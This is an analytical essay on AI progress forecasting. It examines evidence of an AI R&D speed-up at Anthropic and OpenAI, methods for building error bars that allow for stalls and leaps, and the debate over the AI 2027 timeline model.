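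A change in which company leads can make total growth accelerate even when no company has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this possibility for revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he had data for. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company earns $90 and triples its revenue every year while another earns $10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third. The total can never grow more than tenfold in a year, so this acceleration can't be extrapolated indefinitely.

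### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with its researchers. The team did not try the models itself.

Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, mostly internal ones. METR fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of Anthropic's models and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also gives a result that includes other companies' models.

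| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval, from uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times |

The 95% interval for the acceleration is too narrow because it doesn't account for uncertainty about which models to include or how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, the newest models have improved more than its estimate shows. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and that the team wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later pace look faster.

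A single jump in capability can also look like a change in slope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and was much better than its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the trend if only public models are counted. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe because they continue to improve faster than the old trend.

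A lasting change of pace and a one-time jump lead to different forecasts. On METR's chart, the recent slope is about 29 points a year, up from about 15. If the new slope lasts, models gain 29 points in one year and 58 in two. If there was a jump of 14 points and progress then continues at the old rate, they also gain 29 in one year, but only 44 in two.

There may also have been both a jump and a smaller change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models seem to be earlier versions of public ones, so they add less evidence than two independent data points would.

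### What caused the speed-up at Anthropic?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI assistance, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, which is that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and reached Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough then. If the same kind of bend appears at a second company, it seems odd to give it an entirely different cause. This explanation also fits the lower figure of 1.4, since other companies that had already sped up would make Anthropic's change less visible in a combined trend. METR's finding about total compute doesn't refute it, because a company can shift its compute toward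 reinforcement learning without growing the total any faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration is real and mostly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to be helping. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Since good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's final guess is that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive.

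In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster, which is close to the calculated tenfold gain in productivity. But METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji on Slack, as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up. Someone who finds a tenfold gain implausible could just as well conclude that AI caused only part of the speed-up, or that progress hasn't doubled.

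### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on the fit.

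Even a small change in loss reflects a large change in how well a model predicts text. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.156 means the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability about 17% higher on average. At the old rate, that probability rose by about 2% a year.

The commenter gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research improvements at once and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

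The data fit the catch-up account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A sevenfold increase in the rate of progress is easy to get when the earlier trend is nearly flat. If OpenAI had made slightly more progress before 2026, the increase might have been threefold or fourfold. At the fitted rates, the loss fell by about 0.09 in the four years before the break and 0.12 in the nine months after it. The average over the whole period is a little over 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate. If 2026 was mostly a catch-up, this average may be a better guide to the next few years than the slope since February.

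Measurement problems could also have changed the shape of the curve. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text with GPT-4o in 2024. The new tokens tend to be longer and therefore harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later acceleration look larger. The new tokens can't explain why the loss began to fall quickly in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape may be an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the whole pattern, and a sustained fall over several models seems hard to produce by accident.

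On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. This supports the explanation that much of OpenAI's acceleration was catch-up, though both companies may also share a smaller acceleration. The two curves are based on different text, so their slopes can't be compared directly.

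Faster progress in pretraining also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress overall. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell quickly but neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching acceleration. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that OpenAI improved this skill in some years and pretraining in others.

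### What data would separate the explanations?

The competing explanations predict different things for 2027, so that year's results should resolve some of the uncertainty. Companies could resolve more of it sooner by publishing figures they already have.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Data that would help now |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training reached Anthropic a year late | Anthropic's new slope holds steady, and OpenAI shows no second bend | Compute spent on reinforcement learning at each company, by month |
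| AI assistance is speeding up research | Slopes keep getting steeper, at several companies | Progress after adjusting for compute and number of researchers |
| Mythos was a one-off jump | Later models return to the old slope | Training compute for each model |
| OpenAI was catching up in pretraining | Its loss falls more slowly once it has used up the backlog | Loss plotted against training compute, including failed runs |
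| The loss curve is a measurement artifact | The bend shrinks or disappears on other text | Loss per character on a larger, shared set of text |

METR saw some of this for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company supplied figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, which should be enough to check nostalgebraist's explanation. But the public can't see the answer. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In one passage, an Anthropic researcher favors a factor other than AI as the explanation, but the factor is redacted.

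METR kept control of its conclusions, and according to Mowshowitz the team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it's unlikely that they just saw what they were looking for. A forecaster can reasonably give their judgment more weight than the public benchmark data alone would justify. But it comes from one team whose members did not all agree, and outsiders can't check it.

### When scaling "hit a wall"

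Claims of a stall need the same scrutiny. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. Commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling.

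The reports were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, as the loss figures published two years later show, but the conclusion about AI as a whole was wrong. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model that September, and in December it announced o3, whose FrontierMath score was higher than many forecasters had expected for the end of 2025. The capability index rose about twice as fast as before while pretraining was stalled.

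The same claim returned in August 2025 after the release of GPT-5, which many users found underwhelming. The writer Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. The disappointment came mainly from comparing GPT-5 with o3, which had come out only four months earlier, whereas GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. When a company releases models more often, each one will be a smaller step even if progress is just as fast. Models kept improving quickly after GPT-5, and in 2026 even pretraining began to advance again.

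Both claims were based on real observations, but people extended what they saw in one ingredient, or one release, to the whole field. People could make the same mistake in the other direction with OpenAI's loss curve.

### Testing for a break in a trend

Measuring a new slope takes time. Suppose the old trend was 15 points a year and individual models scatter around their trend by about 3 points. With four models released over six months, the estimate of the new slope has a margin of about 16 points a year either way (two standard errors), so even a doubling to 30 would be hard to distinguish from no change. Seven models in the same six months reduce the margin to about 14 points, but seven spread over a full year reduce it to 7. Waiting helps more than collecting additional models from the same few months, especially if some of them are versions of one another.

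Random variation in a long series will also often look like a turning point to someone who is free to choose the date. Epoch AI's method of predicting later models from earlier ones is a good safeguard against this. A simpler one is to write down the suspected break and the slope expected after it, then check them against the next few releases.

Agreement between several metrics is useful only if they can fail separately. Costa examined 71 published measurements of AI progress and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work. If METR's tasks favor recent models, all 52 will be off in the same direction. The ECI isn't fully independent of other benchmarks either, because it is made from them. It may also tend toward straight lines, dprkay suggests, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. Measures that aren't benchmarks, such as customer spending or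 the number of open problems solved, would provide more convincing support, though they have distortions of their own.

The trend should also appear at more than one company. If only one has sped up, a forecaster should check whether it was behind, as Anthropic may have been in reasoning training and OpenAI in pretraining. A catch-up ends roughly where the company would have been without the delay. If several companies speed up at the same time and none had fallen behind, a lasting change is much more likely.

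Finally, a forecaster should ask how much of the bend extra resources could explain. DeepMind's hardware tests allowed a rough adjustment for AlphaGo, but this is much harder for current models. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had both an estimate of training compute and a measured time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate, so outsiders can't yet adjust for training compute in the year when they most need to.

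## How can error bars allow for both stalls and leaps?

A forecaster who doesn't know whether the recent speed-up will last can still give honest error bars. The forecaster can first estimate how uncertain a single steady trend is, then add the ways AI might leave that trend, each with its own probability. The calculation fits in a small spreadsheet and shows how much each assumption matters.

### How far does a steady trend miss?

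Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the falling cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Every year the cost changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If solar panels become unusually cheap one year, the next forecast starts from the new, lower price, with no return to the earlier trend line built in.

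They measured costs on a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps are equal percentage changes. To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average yearly change over the past m years and continued it. The variance of the error (its average square) is then about

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock. The first τ in the brackets comes from the shocks that will happen between now and the forecast date. Independent shocks partly cancel out. If they were the only problem, the typical error would grow with the square root of time, so forecasting four times as far ahead would only double it.

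The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift without knowing its true value. An average of m noisy years is always slightly wrong, and an error of 2% a year adds up to more than 20% after ten years. This part of the error grows in proportion to time and is the larger part whenever the forecast covers more years than the data do. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of σ.

| Years ahead | Drift known exactly | Drift estimated from 20 years | Drift estimated from 5 years |
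|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.0 |

Most AI trends belong in the last column at best, because the faster growth in time horizons began only around 2024.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from beer and acrylic fiber to transistors and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they picked past years and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the five yearly changes before each starting year. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

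The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added one correction for this, the same for every technology, and set its size to match the errors they had observed. With the correction, the predicted spread of errors fitted the real one well.

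Their solar forecast shows how much the correction matters. In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with a σ of 0.15, and they had 33 years of data. Seventeen more years at that rate would bring the price to about $0.15 in 2030. The simple formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76 on the logarithmic scale, which makes the chance of no fall by 2030 about 1%. The correction raises the typical error to 1.03 and the chance to 5%, the figure they published.

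Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost more than halving in an average year, and its typical shock was about as large as that average change. A fast-moving field like AI therefore needs wide error bars, even if its graph looks smooth so far. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead were also slightly too optimistic.

However, the test probably understates stalls. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, so they left out nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to do that. Farmer and Lafond also argue that the real breaks in trend in their data are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That seems right for the 53 technologies they kept, but a forecaster who wants to cover the 13 they left out has to make some further allowance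 for stalls.

### From a level to a date

The formula gives the error in a level at a fixed date. Many AI forecasts instead estimate when AI will reach a fixed level, and this changes the shape of the error bars.

Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and the pace is two doublings a year, give or take one. At that pace, the milestone is five years away. At three doublings a year it is 3.3 years away, and at one it is ten. The uncertainty about pace is symmetrical, but the slow case adds five years while the fast case saves less than two.

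The slowest cases stretch the late tail further. If the forecaster's 80% interval for the pace runs from one to three doublings a year and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 2.7% chance that the pace is below half a doubling a year, which would put the milestone more than 20 years away. That includes about a 0.5% chance that the pace is zero or negative and the milestone never comes. Dividing by an uncertain pace is enough to produce a long late tail, even without a theory of AI winters.

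A real slowdown would widen the range of likely dates again. In reply to a reader's question, a member of the AI Futures Project pointed out that the growth of computing power and research staff is expected to slow in later years. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, progress toward it will be slower too. So if AI seems to be progressing more slowly than expected after a year of data, the forecaster may be less certain of the date than before, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

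### A mixture of three speeds

A forecaster who puts error bars on a single trend still assumes that it is the right trend. For AI agents, the choice of trend matters more than the noise around any one of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 on the original tasks, with an interval of 162 to 223 days. With only models since 2023 and the newer tasks, the estimate is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. The two intervals don't overlap, so neither expresses the real uncertainty.

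A mixture forecast allows for both stalls and leaps by giving a weight to each of several trends. The illustrative example below estimates how long a time horizon of 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure in 2026, would take to grow to 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The example uses the three doubling times already described, for Tesla's driving system and for software agents before and after 2024.

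| Scenario | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 20 months | 68 months | 20% |
| Long-run trend | 7 months | 24 months | 50% |
| Fast trend | 4 months | 14 months | 30% |

Each scenario also needs some noise. Here the actual time falls within a factor of 1.4 of the scenario's time about two-thirds of the time, so the long-run trend usually takes between 17 and 33 months. The probability of reaching the milestone within t months is

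w₁Φ(ln(t/T₁)/s) + w₂Φ(ln(t/T₂)/s) + w₃Φ(ln(t/T₃)/s)

where each w is a scenario's weight, each T is its time from the table, s is the logarithm of 1.4 (0.336), and Φ is the standard bell-curve function that a spreadsheet calls NORM.S.DIST. For t = 24 months, the three scenarios give 0.1%, 51.6% and 95.6%. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives 54.5%.

Repeating this for other values of t gives the whole distribution. The median is about 22 months, or autumn 2028 counting from December 2026. The 80% interval runs from 11 to 68 months, or late 2027 to summer 2032.

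Averaging the doubling times first would be a mistake, because the weighted average of 8.7 months gives a single date about 29 months away and leaves out the disagreement the forecaster was trying to express.

The next table shows how the results change with the assumptions. All figures are in months, and weights are listed in the order stall, long-run trend, fast trend.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
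|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend only | 15 | 24 | 36 |
| Mixture, 20/50/30 | 11 | 22 | 68 |
| More weight on a stall, 40/40/20 | 13 | 30 | 85 |
| More weight on the fast trend, 10/40/50 | 10 | 18 | 45 |
| 20/50/30, plus a 20% chance of an immediate jump | 8 | 20 | 61 |
| 20/50/30, plus a 5% chance of never | 12 | 23 | 84 |

The mixture has nearly the same median as the long-run trend alone, but its interval is almost three times as wide, with most of the extra width on the late side. The early end hardly depends on the weights. Quadrupling the weight on a stall, from 10% to 40%, moves it by only three months but moves the late end by more than three years. People who disagree strongly about stalls can therefore agree about how soon the milestone might come.

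The fifth row adds a 20% chance of a sudden leap, in which the next model brings two extra doublings at once and progress then continues at the scenario's usual speed. Such a leap equals 14 months of progress at the long-run rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial leap. Adding it moves the early end from 11 months to 8, which none of the changes in weights did. Forecasters who leave out jumps will set the early end too late, however carefully they weight the speeds.

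The chance of "never" instead extends the late end of the 80% interval, by 16 months if that chance is 5%. At 10% the interval has no late end, because the probability of reaching the milestone never gets to 90%. A forecaster who sees a one in ten chance that the approach will stall permanently, or that governments will stop it, therefore can't consistently give an 80% interval with a late end.

The example also treats the starting point as known, but it is uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The upper end is about 2.1 doublings above the lower one, or nearly 15 months of progress at seven months per doubling. The example's noise covers part of this uncertainty, but a more careful version would also draw the starting level at random.

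### Events with no trend

Some important events have no graph to extend, such as a collapse in funding or an entirely new way of building AI. The oldest method for these is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers stop the rule from giving 0% to anything that hasn't happened yet. With two AI winters in the 70 years since 1956, it gives 3/72, or about a 4% chance that another begins next year. Over five years, it gives 19%, which is close to the 20% weight on a stall in the example. The match is weak support for that weight, because AI funding has changed so much since the last winter.

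The rule works poorly when the event has never happened. In 1956, before any trials, it would have given a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the first year and 91% within ten. After 70 years without success, it gives a 12% chance in the next ten years (10/81), which may sound more reasonable.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of the rule but replaced its starting point. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and starts the count in 1956. The forecaster chooses a probability for the first trial, using general knowledge such as how often ambitious research fields reach their main goal. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success within the next k trials is

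k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With N = 300 and 70 years of failure, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. It is 5.6% with N = 100 and 0.9% with N = 1,000. The 70 years of failure make surprisingly little difference in these cases. When N is 300, they lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370.

The definition of a trial matters as much as N. Davidson also counted trials in years of researchers' work and in computing power, both of which have grown quickly. If trials are units of research, and the next ten years see as much AI research as all the years since 1956, Laplace's original rule gives a chance of almost 50% instead of 12%. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

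Davidson's method gives a rough answer for someone who knows only how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI. By late 2026, forecasters know much more than that, and measurements of what AI can do should count for far more than the number of years since 1956. The method is still useful for things that have no measurements, such as the "never" and "sudden jump" rows in the table. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the method, went too far in calling the method useless because there is no clear first trial and so no sensible probability for one.

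### Widening by past misses

All these calculations leave out mistakes the forecaster hasn't thought of. The forecaster's record is the best guide to how large these mistakes are, and the forecaster can use the bell curve to turn that record into a rough correction.

In the survey of forecasts for 2025, the 80% intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the outcome only 58% of the time. An interval with 58% coverage extends 0.81 standard errors on each side of the median, while an 80% interval should extend 1.28, so those intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide. Applying the same correction to the mixture on a logarithmic scale widens its interval from 11–68 months to about 8–130 months, with an upper end of nearly 11 years.

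Whether to apply this correction depends on which forecasting record is relevant. The same people's intervals for benchmarks contained the outcome 81% of the time and needed no widening. A time horizon is much more like a benchmark than like revenue, but the example looks several years ahead and those forecasts covered only one, so a correction between 1 (no widening) and 1.6 seems reasonable.

Farmer and Lafond did something similar when they set their correction to match observed errors. They also cite earlier research showing that intervals are too narrow when based on how well a model fits its own past data, so the intervals need to reflect errors on outcomes the forecaster hadn't seen.

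A forecasting record can show bias as well as overconfidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had expected it to be slightly faster, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Widening the interval on both sides is safer than moving every date earlier, because the direction of the bias has changed before. Forecasts from 2016 and 2017 were slightly too fast, and someone who had corrected for that by moving dates later would have done even worse in 2022.

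Forecasters often widen their error bars on only one side. In August 2026 the forecaster Brendan Halstead thought his group's model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of the Automated Coder milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns". This moved probability to later dates, which allowed for unknown obstacles but not for unknown accelerations, and within three months an acceleration surprised the group.

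### AI 2027 as a test case

That group is the AI Futures Project. Its best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a good test of these methods because so many people have examined how it was made. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication and suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

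The story came with a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two versions started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and extended the trend until the horizon reached a threshold. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set the threshold at ten years, and another, Nikola Jurkovic, set it at a month and a half. Both gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

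The model was a mixture, with noise added to many of its inputs. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a computational physicist who worked through the published code, argued that one part of the model determined the result almost regardless of the data.

The problem is easiest to see by adding up the doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

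4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months but never passes it, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of working time is about 16 doublings, which takes 37 months on this curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, would take another 36 doublings but add only 8 months. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, those 36 doublings would add more than 13 years.

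A Reddit user tried this with the original code, which also included noise and other kinds of growth. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. A forecast meant to be based on measured progress shouldn't give nearly the same most likely date for an AI with almost no ability.

titotal found other weaknesses too. The model had no uncertainty about the starting horizon or the 10% figure. Its "exponential" case also sped up, because it included a separate allowance for AI helping with research. Run backward, that allowance implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up one part of the work by only 3 to 30%.

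The critique's most useful demonstration for other forecasters compares two curves. Both have three adjustable numbers, bend upward, and fit METR's measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. They put superhuman coding anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. Eleven data points aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so forecasters have to use judgment, and error bars that reflect the full uncertainty have to account for that choice.

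Lifland thanked titotal for the corrections and paid a $500 bounty for them, but argued that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. AI Futures Project's main argument for the steep curve was that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. An AI may need fewer new skills to go from a one-month project to a two-month one than from a one-day task to a two-day one. titotal doubted this, because an amateur with tutorials can often manage a week's work but not a year's. The group said in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it disagreed with most of the criticisms and that the mistakes did not make the model bad.

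In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. That is fair for some of the details, because a forecast of something new can't rest on old data alone, but it doesn't answer the objection to the steep curve. Using a curve that the data don't support can be reasonable, but fixing its steepness at exactly 10% overstates how much anyone knows.

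### How the forecast changed

Lifland soon added uncertainty about the steepness, and the median in his preferred version moved to 2030. The group then built a larger model with 33 adjustable numbers, but it was still very sensitive to the same assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing only the number for how quickly doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

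Kwa built an alternative model that uses eight numbers and no time horizons. On deliberately cautious assumptions, its median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. The model's simplicity makes it easier to see what drives the result, but the result is untested. Kwa wanted to check the model against the past but concluded that this probably wasn't possible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. This is a serious limit on all such models. Farmer and Lafond could estimate the size of their errors from thousands of old forecasts, but there is no completed case of AI automating its own development to test these models against.

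In August 2026 the group moved closer to a full mixture forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combined three estimates of when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on time horizons, one on AI companies' revenue, and one on "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster chose their own weights, and they trusted uplift most.

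For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

Raising the uplift threshold from 20 times to 32 times adds less than four months. By contrast, Jurkovic's and Lifland's original thresholds for the time horizon were more than six doublings apart. The uplift method is therefore much less sensitive to how the goal is defined, but it depends heavily on present-day uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from that value would move the date to 2030.

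Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the same person had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been biased without noticing. Even methods that use different data can err in the same direction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's study, compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product had been made. When one was too high or too low, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount. Averaging methods like these therefore does little to reduce the error, and their agreement is not a good reason to narrow an interval.

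The next update came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given that speedup less than a 4% chance by November.

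The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would give up all its human researchers before it gave up AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Most of their simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of the large model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

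One surprise doesn't prove that the August error bars were too narrow, and METR's estimate is itself uncertain. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the August forecasts were about right and the November ones moved too far. But titotal's warning that the group underestimated its uncertainty looks sound, even though most critics expected a surprise in the opposite direction.

It's too early to say whether *AI 2027* was right. In August the group judged that most measured quantities were moving at 70 to 90% of the story's pace. But according to the November estimate, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, that won't show the steep curve was correct, because one of titotal's six curves used plain exponential growth at the 2024–2025 pace and also reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027.

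These dates are also conditional, because since August the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Kwa similarly expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 in any reasonable model unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. An estimate of the overall chance that the event happens has to include those cases. If the conditional forecast is 80% and there is a 25% chance of a stall or deliberate slowdown long enough to prevent the event, the overall chance is 60%.

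### Aren't the weights just guesses?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the right weights. Someone who chooses 20/50/30 could have chosen 40/40/20, and the formulas make either look more scientific than it is. titotal declined to offer a rival model for a similar reason, and advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

The weights are guesses, but a forecaster who extends a single line is also guessing, because that gives the line a weight of 100%, a far bolder guess than 50%. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, argues that imperfect models are still useful for making decisions. That argument is much stronger for three numbers in a table, which people can see and change, than for a model whose most important guess is hidden in the shape of a curve.

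Forecasters can also update the weights as evidence comes in, because the horizon grows at a different rate in each scenario. After eight months, it would have doubled 0.4 times in the stall scenario, 1.1 times on the long-run trend and twice on the fast trend. Suppose that measurements are typically off by half a doubling. If the horizon has doubled twice by then, Bayes' rule changes the weights from 20/50/30 to about 0/28/72. If it has grown by only half a doubling, they become about 47/52/1. People who start with different weights will end up much closer together, provided they agree on how to measure the horizon.

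This calculation is flawed because it treats each scenario as permanent, so two quick doublings seem to rule out a stall. They only rule out a stall that has already begun, and one could still start the following year. A simple remedy is to move some of the weight back toward the starting values after every update, so that no scenario ever falls below 5% or 10%. A forecaster who had dropped the fast scenario in late 2024 because pretraining was disappointing would have seen o3 show the mistake within weeks.

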